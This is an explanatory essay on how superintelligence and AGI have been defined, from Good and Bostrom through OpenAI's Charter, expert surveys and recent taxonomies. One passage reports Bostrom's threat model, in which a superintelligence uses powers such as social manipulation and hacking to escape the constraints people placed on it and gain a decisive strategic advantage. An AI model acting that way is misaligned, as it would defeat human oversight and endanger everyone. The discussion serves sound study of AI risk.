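# How superintelligence is defined: economically valuable work, emotional intelligence, creativity and wisdom

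## What does a definition of superintelligence have to settle?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human ability across a very wide range of tasks. When the intellect is a machine, writers usually call it artificial superintelligence, or ASI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize the term, which he defined as an intellect much better than the best human brains in practically every field. AI companies, forecasters and lawmakers now all use it, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. "Smarter than humans" is roughly right, but a definition also has to specify which humans, and smarter at what.

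### Narrow systems, AGI and superintelligence

Machines have beaten people at single tasks for decades without earning the name. Take chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, puts the best chess engine of 2024 at an Elo rating of 3643. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014. Elo ratings predict results: a player who is $d$ points ahead can expect to score

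$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

per game, counting a draw as half. The gap here is 761 points, which gives 98.8%. (Engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, and people against other people, so the decimal deserves little trust.) The same engine cannot summarise a newspaper article.

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence more accurately than the best scientists. Predicting protein shapes is far more useful than playing chess, but it is still one task.

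*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, and generality is the range of tasks it does that well. AlphaFold and the chess engine Stockfish both reach the top performance level, "Superhuman", but only on a narrow set of tasks. A system that reached that level across a wide range of tasks would be an artificial superintelligence (ASI), and Morris and colleagues knew of none in 2023.

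The intermediate idea, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use the term for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare the system with a well-educated adult instead. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, sets a much higher standard and reserves "full" AGI for systems at or above the level of top experts in essentially everything cognitive.

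| | AGI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | At least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks ("Competent AGI") | Better than every human across a wide range of non-physical tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues | The median human on most cognitive tasks | Better than large groups of experts on virtually all tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult's versatility and proficiency | Far better than humans in virtually all domains of interest |
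| Keep the Future Human | Top experts' level or above on essentially all cognitive tasks | Far better than collective human expertise across all domains |

A machine that narrowly beat the best human at every cognitive task would count as an ASI for Morris and colleagues but only as an AGI for Aguirre. A machine that only equalled the experts is also hard to classify, because nobody is an expert at everything. Genewein and colleagues concede that expert-level ability across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

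### The choices every definition makes

Any definition has to fix the set of tasks. At the wide end stands the measure that Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed for the intelligence of an agent $\pi$:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected reward in that environment, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Simpler environments therefore get more weight. Nearly all of these tasks interest no one, and Genewein and colleagues mention that one could restrict the set to tasks of current and future human interest.

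Most definitions start from what people do, so they have to settle whether physical skills count. Morris and colleagues don't require them, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's proposed tests for AGI include cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which takes a robot. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) questions whether humans, the template for these definitions, are truly general at all. If they aren't, "everything a human can do" covers less than it seems to.

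A definition also has to settle which humans the system is compared with. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, objects to the phrase "human-level AI" because people differ enormously at any given kind of mental work. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate people. The choice makes a large difference for rare skills. Most adults cannot read a brain scan at all, so a system could beat the median adult at it and still be useless to a hospital.

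At the other extreme, Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. They fix the date because better tools make people more capable. Without a cut-off, the bar would rise with every invention, and humans could eventually match any ASI by building one and asking it for the answer.

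A definition has to settle how far a superintelligent system must outperform humans. Morris and colleagues require only that it outperform everyone, by any margin. Hendrycks and colleagues, citing Bostrom, require that it "greatly exceeds" human performance, but give no number. A lead in chess can be measured in rating points, but it is much less clear what it would mean to be twice as good as the best nurse or diplomat. A definition that requires a wide margin on every task assumes that such a margin can be defined for each one.

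The last group of choices concerns the conditions under which the contest takes place, and they are easy to overlook.

- *Cost.* Surveys of AI researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply" than human workers. A system that drafted perfect contracts for a million dollars each would fail that condition, and would pass any definition without a price in it.
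- *Speed.* A system that fixes a software bug in one minute is worth more than one that takes six hours, as Burnell and colleagues point out, even if both fixes are correct. Genewein and colleagues want their ASI to be faster than its human rivals by a factor of ten or so.
- *Autonomy.* Aguirre treats independence of action as one of three components of AGI, next to generality and intelligence. Morris and colleagues keep it apart from capability, because the owner of a very capable system may still choose to run it as a tool under close human control.
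- *Tools.* Give a system a search engine during a test of its memory for historical events, and the test measures its ability to search. Burnell and colleagues would at least give the human participants the same tools.
- *Deployment.* Morris and colleagues think it sufficient that a system could do the work. If a definition requires that the system actually replace workers, then a licensing rule or a strike can delay the arrival of AGI without changing anything about the machine.

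### Work, cognition and lists of abilities

Most definitions can be grouped into a few families by what they count. A work-based definition counts success at jobs or paid tasks. The best-known example is in OpenAI's Charter, which uses the phrase "most economically valuable work". METR's *AGI*, an overview by a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses another work-based definition: AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including complex projects that last months.

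A cognition-based definition counts performance on cognitive tasks, whether or not anyone pays for them. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten domains from a standard psychological model of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. They deliberately leave out specialised know-how that is valuable mainly because employers want it. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks so well and affordably that human labour becomes economically obsolete.

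A capacity list names particular abilities in which a system must surpass humans. The usual model is Bostrom's wording, which singles out scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Capacity lists can overlap with cognition-based definitions. Burnell and colleagues, for example, divide cognition into ten faculties, and their scheme becomes a capacity list if a system must pass all ten. The ten include social cognition, but creativity is not a separate faculty because they doubt that anyone can isolate it and measure it objectively.

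Whether a system counts as superintelligent can depend on one word in the definition. Suppose a system does physics better than any laboratory on Earth but would make a poor nurse. Suppose also that it outperforms people at jobs that account for 70% of all wages, and that nursing is not one of those jobs. The system meets a work-based definition that uses the word "most". If the word is changed to "every", as in HLMI, its poor nursing is enough to disqualify it.

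To apply a cognition-based definition to a system that is bad at nursing, one needs to know why it is bad. If it has no hands and cannot lift a patient or find a vein, the failure is physical and doesn't count. But if it misreads people, and takes a frightened patient's "I'm fine" at face value, that is a cognitive failure, and its weight depends on how the definition divides up cognition. Under the scheme of Burnell and colleagues, it would lower the score for one whole faculty, social cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues spread social intelligence over general knowledge, reasoning and visual processing, so the same weakness would take a few points off each and might barely change the total.

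If a definition lists the capacities required for superintelligence and includes social skill, a system without hands can qualify as superintelligent, but one that misreads people cannot, however good it is at physics.

Real systems are also uneven. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. They call such a profile "jagged". The more jagged a system's profile is, the more the verdict on it depends on the aggregation rule, which turns many scores into one.

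### Defining a thing and testing for it

A definition states what superintelligence is, while a test gives evidence about whether a given system has it. Such tests can give the wrong result more often than one might expect.

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Morris and colleagues note that modern language models pass some versions, and that in practice the test often shows how easy it is to fool people. The natural conclusion is that the test was weak evidence for what people cared about, not that those models are AGIs.

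Newer benchmarks have a similar weakness. Developers sometimes train a model on questions very similar to those in the test, which raises its score without a matching rise in ability. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore distinguish solving a dataset from solving a task, and they usually treat solving the dataset as necessary but not sufficient for solving the task. According to Morris and colleagues, a single task that people can typically do and the system cannot is enough to show that the system falls short of a given level of AGI. A pass is always provisional, because the system might fail the next task. They think a broad enough benchmark would be enough, for practical purposes, to show that a system has reached a given level, but they do not offer one.

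Legg and Hutter hoped for a definition that could also serve as a practical test. Their formula is extremely precise, but no program can compute $K(\mu)$ for every environment, so anyone who uses the measure has to approximate it. By contrast, OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly used a threshold for AGI of $100 billion in profit generated by an AI, which ordinary accounting could check. But profit is a poor definition of general intelligence. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

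Paid work can serve as a definition of superintelligence or as a test for it. Someone may deny that superintelligence consists in outperforming people at their jobs and still think that a machine that did so would very probably be superintelligent. An objection to the definition therefore doesn't rule out using paid work as a test. The definition could also be right even if a particular set of job-like test questions is flawed.

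### Who relies on the word

Forecasters need a clear definition because their dates can be compared only if they are predicting the same thing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists several forecasts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass a version of the Turing test by 2029. In its later, detailed form, this test requires the machine to fool at least two of three judges in two-hour interviews. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. The 18-year gap doesn't necessarily mean that they disagree with Kurzweil about the pace of progress, since a machine could fool the judges long before it could do every task more cheaply than people.

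Contracts and laws need a definition because rights and duties attach to it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review that collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, distinguishes between defining terms to build AI, to study its effects and to regulate it, and suggests that one definition need not suit all three purposes. A poor choice is hard to fix once it is in a statute. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and initially set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so quickly that officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade. A term without a number is also risky, because courts in many countries read legal terms in their ordinary sense, and the ordinary sense of "superintelligence" may differ from what the drafters' technical advisers had in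 mind.

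## Who first defined superintelligence, and which abilities did they name?

The technical sense of "superintelligence" goes back to the British statistician Good, who used the word "ultraintelligent". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition covers all intellectual activities, compares the machine with the cleverest individuals, and requires a large lead, though Good gave no measure of "far". It sets no condition about price, speed or autonomy.

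### From "all intellectual activities" to better machines

Good's best-known conclusion depends on the word "all". Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is a far better designer of machines than any human.
4. So it can design a machine better than itself, which can design a better one again, and so on.

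Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Step 4 needs an extra assumption, that the machine is a better designer than the whole team that built it. If the first such machine is roughly the best that human designers can build, a much better designer should be able to improve on it. But the definition compares the machine with individual people, and nobody expects one person to build it. (Good estimated that simulating a brain neuron by neuron would cost about a hundred billion dollars.) A machine could outdo each engineer on the project and still do worse than all of them together. The word "far" in the definition makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

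The argument also depends on the definition's breadth. If "all" were replaced with "most", machine design might be an exception, and the explosion would no longer follow from the definition alone. One would also have to show that the machine is good at designing machines.

The physicist B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could reach ultraintelligence for twice the cost, though he gave no calculation for that figure.

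Good did try to estimate what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. An ultraintelligent machine would by definition be worth far more, and Good suggested a "megakeynes", or £10<sup>17</sup>. He added that the value could be negative, because the machine might also make the human race redundant. Good treated economic value as a consequence of the machine's ability, and his definition doesn't mention it.

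Good's definition did not list particular abilities, but he discussed several when he explained what the machine would need. It would have to handle ordinary language very well, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. It would translate, and perhaps write fine prose and poetry at high speed. He suspected that scientific imagination might require natural language. He also thought that imagination is less mysterious than it looks, at least in chess, where many ideas that take imagination from an amateur are routine for a master. He did not discuss social skill or wisdom there, and one could argue either way about whether calming an angry neighbour is an "intellectual activity".

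### Did von Neumann use the word first?

Nerlich (2024), in *Superintelligence*, traced the word "superintelligence" through the Oxford English Dictionary, where the earliest example dates from 1822 and refers to God. The modern sense, greater than normal intelligence, was established by about 1876. An explainer in the Indian magazine Business Today wrongly credits the mathematician John von Neumann, who was born in 1903, with the first use of the term in the early 1950s, and gives no source.

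Von Neumann could still have been the first to apply the word to machines, but the passages usually connected with him don't show it. One is a remark that accelerating technology seems to be approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Smith points out in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes* that these are not von Neumann's own words. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam was paraphrasing him in a tribute written after his death in 1957. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge adds in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technological progress in mind, not the creation of a superhuman intellect.

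A lecture that von Neumann gave in 1948 and published in 1951 comes closer. He argued that automata above a certain level of complexity could reproduce themselves or even construct "higher entities", while those below it could only build things simpler than themselves. This anticipates part of step 4 above, but his subject was complexity, and he did not compare the automata with human minds. Neither passage contains the word "superintelligence".

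The general idea predates 1965. The timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and a 1959 text in which Good already described the intelligence explosion. Turing's prediction doesn't specify which powers machines would outstrip or by how much.

The word "superintelligence" may have first been applied to machines in fiction, and newspapers picked it up from there. The earliest use Nerlich found in English-language news is in a 1977 article on *Michaelmas*, Algis Budrys's novel about a newsman and his immensely powerful AI. By 1981 a newspaper was writing about a coming debate on "creating superintelligence" in reality.

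### The list of 1998

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The definition gives three examples: social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. He wrote the paper in 1997, a futures journal published it the next year, and a philosophy journal reprinted it in 2006.

Scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills are strange examples of fields. People need wisdom in medicine, politics and family life, for instance, so a system that lacked it would probably fall short in many fields at once. Bostrom did not define the three abilities or explain why he picked them, and he restricted creativity to the scientific kind. Novels still fall under "practically every field", but "practically" allows a few exceptions, so a machine that wrote bad novels might still qualify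 as superintelligent. A machine with poor social skills would be harder to call superintelligent, because the definition explicitly includes them.

Bostrom deliberately left open what the intellect is made of. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue "or what have you". He also left open whether it is conscious and has subjective experiences. Good had likewise treated whether a machine could feel pain as an ethical problem, separate from his definition.

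If a superintelligence doesn't have to be conscious, "social skills" must refer to what it can do with people, such as winning their trust or settling a quarrel, whether or not it feels anything. Someone who thinks real sympathy requires feeling will therefore want a stricter definition than Bostrom's.

Companies and the scientific community don't qualify, even though they do things that no individual can. Bostrom's reasons were that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The breadth requirement is demanding because an achievement such as sequencing the human genome doesn't make up for weaknesses like this.

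Human experts cannot transfer their skill directly to others, but Bostrom noted that an artificial intellect that excelled in one field could pass its program or network weights to other machines, which would then perform at the same level without any training. He was less sure that engineers could combine the best parts of several such systems into one, which he thought would depend on how modular and standardised the systems were. Combining them matters more for a definition that requires excellence in practically every field, because a group of systems that each excel in one field may not count as a single intellect.

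### What changed in 2014

In *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), Bostrom defines a superintelligence without listing specific abilities, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Erler and Müller, *AI as IA*, 2025). He again leaves open how the intellect works and whether it has qualia, the felt qualities of experience. This time he explains that consciousness might matter greatly for moral questions, but the book is mainly about the causes and consequences of superintelligence.

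He gives no reason in that passage for leaving out scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, and he does not mention the earlier list. The omission does not show that he had stopped thinking them necessary. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, an essay for the website Edge, had already used a definition without a list. Earlier in that essay, however, he said that by "intelligence" he meant a whole range of cognitive capacities, and he mentioned creativity, social intuition and wisdom. The 2009 definition therefore still covers the three abilities, through the meaning of "intelligence". Whether "cognitive performance" in the 2014 definition also covers them is a matter of interpretation.

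| | Range | Compared with | Lead | Abilities named in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | All intellectual activities | Any man, however clever | Far surpasses | None |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Practically every field | The best human brains | Much smarter | Scientific creativity, general wisdom, social skills |
| Bostrom, 2009 | Every significant cognitive domain | The best human brains | Vastly outperforms | None |
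| Bostrom, 2014 | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans | Greatly exceeds | None |

The 2014 definition also adds the words "of interest", which leaves open whose interest counts. A military planner and a hospice nurse would choose different domains. The new wording also drops the comparison with the *best* brains. Read literally, it could refer to typical humans, and greatly exceeding a typical person at physics is a much lower bar than greatly exceeding Einstein.

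That is probably not what Bostrom intended. In a lecture on the dangers of AI, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes a second wording from the book, which describes superintelligences as intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds" across many domains. According to Wilks, Bostrom concedes that this is vague. The second wording again makes the best human minds the comparison, and the word "current" excludes future, enhanced humans. However, "many" domains is weaker than "virtually all", so a system that excelled in forty domains and failed in twenty would satisfy only the second wording.

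People kept using the 1998 list after the book came out. Ten years later, Nerlich introduced the book and then gave the older definition as Bostrom's. She also found the older wording, without attribution, in a 2024 news item. "Bostrom's definition" may therefore mean either the 1998 one, which explicitly requires social skills, or the book's, which doesn't.

### Three forms of superintelligence

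In its opening post, an online *Superintelligence Reading Group* quoted the definition from page 22 of the book and promised that its vagueness would clear up later. The book's third chapter adds an account of the different ways an intellect can be "super". *Superintelligence 5*, the group's guide to that chapter, summarises three forms.

- A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster.
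- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that interact. It is best at work that splits into parts, and it improves when someone adds more members or organises them better.
- A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals can't.

The guide's example is looking up a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. Each form is therefore especially good at different tasks, which the guide calls its "direct reach". But any of the three could eventually build the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same.

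This may be true, but it makes the definition harder to apply. A definition based on performance concerns what a system can do, and being able to eventually build something else that can do it is a much weaker condition. By that standard, human civilisation would have the same reach given enough time.

A mind that is merely faster than a human's is the hardest case for Bostrom's 1998 definition. His paper used the phrase "weak superintelligence" for an intellect with about the same abilities as a human brain but much greater speed. If an ordinary person's mind ran ten thousand times faster, a one-minute pause in a conversation would give it almost seven days to think about its reply. It would win most arguments, and it could finish a doctorate in a morning if it could get the books fast enough. But it would still have the judgement and tact of the original person. If that person tends to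 misread grief as anger, a week of extra thought may not help. It is therefore doubtful that such a mind would be "much smarter" than the best human brains in wisdom and social skills, as the 1998 definition requires.

The collective form can be reconciled with the exclusion of companies if its members have to be integrated closely enough to act as one intellect. *Superintelligence 5* notes that companies, governments and academic fields move slowly compared with the people in them. A tightly linked group of programs might not have this problem, and could hold a conversation in real time.

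Erler and Müller report that Bostrom's book also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass humans in only one area. Chess engines already qualify in that sense, so anyone who asks when superintelligence will arrive must mean the general kind.

### Superpowers

Bostrom's 2014 book also lists abilities, though not to define superintelligence. He argues that a machine more intelligent than humans would soon develop six "cognitive superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. With these it could escape the constraints people had placed on it. It would then probably gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a position in which no power on Earth could stop it.

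The 1998 list sets conditions for counting as a superintelligence, while the superpowers are predictions about what a superintelligence would be able to do. The superpowers also reflect the book's concern with danger. They include social manipulation but not other social skills, such as comforting people and cooperating with them. Technology research overlaps with scientific creativity. Wisdom has no clear counterpart, because even strategising, the nearest, doesn't require choosing sensible goals.

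Economic productivity is one of Bostrom's six powers. He expected a superintelligence to be good at valuable work but did not define it by such work, although the expert survey he ran with Müller did use human professions as its standard. A machine could have the other five powers and earn nothing, for instance if its owners kept it locked in a laboratory.

### Does the book use "intelligence" in one sense?

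The pseudonymous critic Fods12 (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it does not. The post distinguishes three meanings in the book:

- *breadth*, the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do (page 22);
- *a single quantity*, a measurable amount of general mental effectiveness, somewhat like IQ (pages 70 and 76);
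- *planning skill*, meaning skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends (page 107).

Using a word in several senses is harmless unless an argument depends on the word keeping one meaning. Fods12 claims that Bostrom's main argument does, and that no single meaning makes all of its conclusions plausible. Several readers defended Bostrom on the forum, but no reply was posted under his name.

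The dispute about self-improvement is the most technical. Bostrom, like Good, reasons that a machine which beats humans at every cognitive task also beats them at building AI. That uses breadth. He then models intelligence as something that grows in proportion to its present level:

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=kI,\qquad I(t)=I_0e^{kt}$$

This is exponential growth, and it requires a single quantity $I$. Fods12 objects that if intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, there is no such quantity to put into the equation.

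One reader answered that several abilities can drive each other upwards. Let $x$ be a system's skill at programming and $y$ its skill at designing chips, and suppose that each speeds up progress in the other:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=ay,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=bx,\qquad a,b>0$$

If both skills start above zero, both end up growing like $e^{\sqrt{ab}\,t}$, although neither improves itself directly. So explosive growth doesn't require a single quantity. Fods12 accepted that this was possible, but replied that Bostrom had not made this argument and that abilities might also inhibit one another. If the second equation is changed to $dy/dt=-bx$, so that one skill inhibits the other, the two oscillate instead of growing explosively. With dozens of abilities, the outcome depends on dozens of such interactions, and neither side offered any measurements of them. The criticism therefore weakens Bostrom's argument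 for rapid growth but doesn't refute it.

On the superpowers, Fods12 says that planning skill alone would not give a machine fluent language or the ability to manipulate people, which seems right. But if intelligence means breadth, a superintelligence would have most of the superpowers almost by definition, since persuasion and software are surely domains of interest. Under that definition, "superintelligence will be built" is a much stronger claim, because it implies that somebody will build a machine that excels at persuasion.

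The remaining dispute is over Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's level of intelligence is independent of its final goals, so a very intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only final goal. Fods12 finds this plausible for planning skill, but broad intelligence also includes pondering moral dilemmas, interpreting poetry, forming social connections and examining one's own desires. Fods12 argues that a machine that did all of this well would find reasons to give up on paperclips.

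Readers replied that great ability and terrible aims often go together in people. One imagined a paperclip machine that faces a moral dilemma, simulates several clever humans at high speed and reports their answer. Fods12 objected that the moral ability would then belong to the simulated humans. But Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, regardless of how the system produces it, so the answer would count as the machine's own.

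The readers have the better case under the 2014 definition, because it concerns what a system can do and sets no condition on its goals. The 1998 definition is less clear because it requires general wisdom, which on some accounts means having good ends as well as good judgement. If one of those accounts is right, a machine that turned the world into paperclips would not be a superintelligence in the 1998 sense, however well it planned.

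## How did economically valuable work become the yardstick?

The work-based wording developed in definitions of AGI and human-level AI. Neither Good nor Bostrom defined superintelligence by paid work. The wording was applied to superintelligence separately in a survey question written in 2012 and, later, through loose reuse of a phrase OpenAI had written about AGI.

### Mines, factories and battles

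Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) contains an early version of this yardstick. The paper is about arms races and mostly discusses molecular manufacturing, but one section defines "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. METR quotes this as an early definition of AGI.

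Gubrud's examples include running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. The system doesn't have to be conscious, and it only needs competence that is strictly relevant to its application. A system that ran a mine would therefore need to understand miners only if it had to manage them.

He defined AGI by its usefulness because he feared its use in war. During the Cold War, he argued, people limited the scale of arms production more than materials or technology did. People get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight senseless wars. If machines could replace human brains at every stage, a country could order its whole war machine into action without delay or resistance. His argument requires machines that can take over essentially *any* phase, whether or not they can write good poetry, because a single stage that still needed people could hold up all the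 rest.

The words "rival or surpass" cover both human-level systems and superintelligent ones. Gubrud doubted that the human level would last long as a separate stage, because a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass people. It would never need a break, would have direct access to databases, and could be copied without each copy needing twenty years of education.

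### A test made of jobs

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" for human-level AI, which measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do. His lecture slides list it with the Turing test as a possible answer to how we would know that a computational system is intelligent. His sample jobs include receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so the test covers physical work too.

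The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) compares several practical definitions of AGI. One requires a robot to enrol at a university, take classes as humans do and get a degree. The article rates the employment test as even more demanding, which seems right, since many graduates would be bad at jobs such as roofing.

A share of jobs is a scale, whereas the Turing test is something a machine passes or fails. But one has to decide how to count the jobs. Let $a_i$ be 1 if machines can do job $i$ and 0 if they can't, and let $w_i$ be the weight of that job. The share is then

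$$S=\frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose an economy has ten occupations and machines can do six of them. Those six account for 30% of workers and 20% of total wages. $S$ is 60% if every occupation has the same weight, 30% if occupations are weighted by number of workers, and 20% if they are weighted by wages. Whether machines can do "most" work in this economy therefore depends on the weights. Later definitions that use the word "most" have the same problem.

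### Professions in a survey of experts

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey from 2012 and 2013 that used professions as the standard for both human-level machines and superintelligence. They chose this standard because they found "human-level intelligence" elusive, and the term made some experts reluctant to answer. They also wanted to avoid established terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", which would have linked the questionnaire to particular groups.

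They therefore coined a new term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and defined it by what a machine can do: "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Taken literally, the criterion is also oddly easy to meet. A typical human cannot perform surgery, so a machine that cannot perform it either does it "at least as well". Presumably the comparison is with a typical surgeon. Müller and Bostrom themselves regretted not specifying whether "most" referred to most professions or to the professions that most working people have. In the example above, that is the difference between 60% and 30%.

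A later question was about superintelligence but didn't use the term. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. They then estimated how likely it was that, within two and within thirty years of that point, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

This differs from Bostrom's 2014 definition, which the same paper quotes in its introduction. The survey's definition is stricter in comparing machines with "every human" rather than just "humans", but it covers a narrower range, since "most professions" is much less than "virtually all domains of interest". A machine that far surpassed every lawyer, engineer and accountant, but did not know how to raise a child, might be superintelligent by the survey's definition and not by the book's.

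It was probably the first survey question to describe superintelligence in terms of professions. Müller and Bostrom list the earlier polls they knew of, and as they describe them, none used professions:

- In the early 1970s Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about computers with "intelligence at adult human level".
- Participants at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College estimated when machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence.
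- An informal survey by Bruce Klein in 2007 asked when "greater-than-human level AI" might appear.
- A poll at a 2009 conference on AGI asked when machines would pass a Turing test, pass a third-grade school exam and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize.
- At a 2011 conference, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom asked about "human-level machine intelligence".

An essay or poll that isn't on this list may have used such wording earlier. But the 2011 poll, which Bostrom co-ran, did not yet use professions as the measure.

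The new survey went to four groups and got 170 responses.

| Group | Responses | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% |
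| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% |

For superintelligence within two years of HLMI, the overall median was only 10%.

The overall figures depend heavily on who answered. People from the AGI conferences supplied 42% of the responses and were by far the most confident that superintelligence would follow within thirty years. The most-cited authors thought the odds were about even. The dates for HLMI also leave out everyone who answered "never". Seven respondents thought the probability of HLMI would never reach 50%, and 28 thought it would never reach 90%. Counting "never" as a very late date could only have moved the medians later or left them unchanged.

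### The Charter's definition of AGI

OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of the principles behind its mission, in April 2018. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "superintelligence" does not appear in it.

The Charter's wording is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's HLMI because it requires systems to be highly autonomous and to outperform humans, whereas HLMI only had to do "at least as well". But the Charter doesn't specify which humans the systems have to outperform, set a condition about cost, or exclude physical work. "Economically valuable" suggests weighting jobs by their value, as in the 20% case above, but "most" could also mean a share of tasks or of working hours.

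The Charter doesn't explain why OpenAI chose this definition, and it cites no earlier one. OpenAI may have drawn on Nilsson or on the survey, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that it did. The definition does suit the Charter, much of which is about sharing the benefits of AGI broadly and preventing undue concentration of power, because both become pressing once machines can do most of the work people do for a living.

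One of OpenAI's promises depends on the definition. If a safety-conscious project whose values are aligned with OpenAI's comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI undertakes to stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". To apply this, somebody would have to judge how far a rival is from outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and the answer could differ by years depending on what "most" means. (Contracts that refer to AGI have the same difficulty.)

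Other definitions refer to the economy but not to jobs or tasks. Besides the $100 billion profit threshold, METR lists a definition of AGI based on 10% growth in world GDP, which it traces to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Under the Charter's definition, a system could be AGI before anyone had put it to work. It would meet a growth threshold only after companies had used it widely and the effects had shown up in national accounts.

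### From AGI to superintelligence

OpenAI has distinguished superintelligence from AGI. In May 2023 its leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a post on the governance of superintelligence, which they defined as future systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. Two months later the company announced a research team for aligning such systems and explained that it used "superintelligence" instead of "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence.

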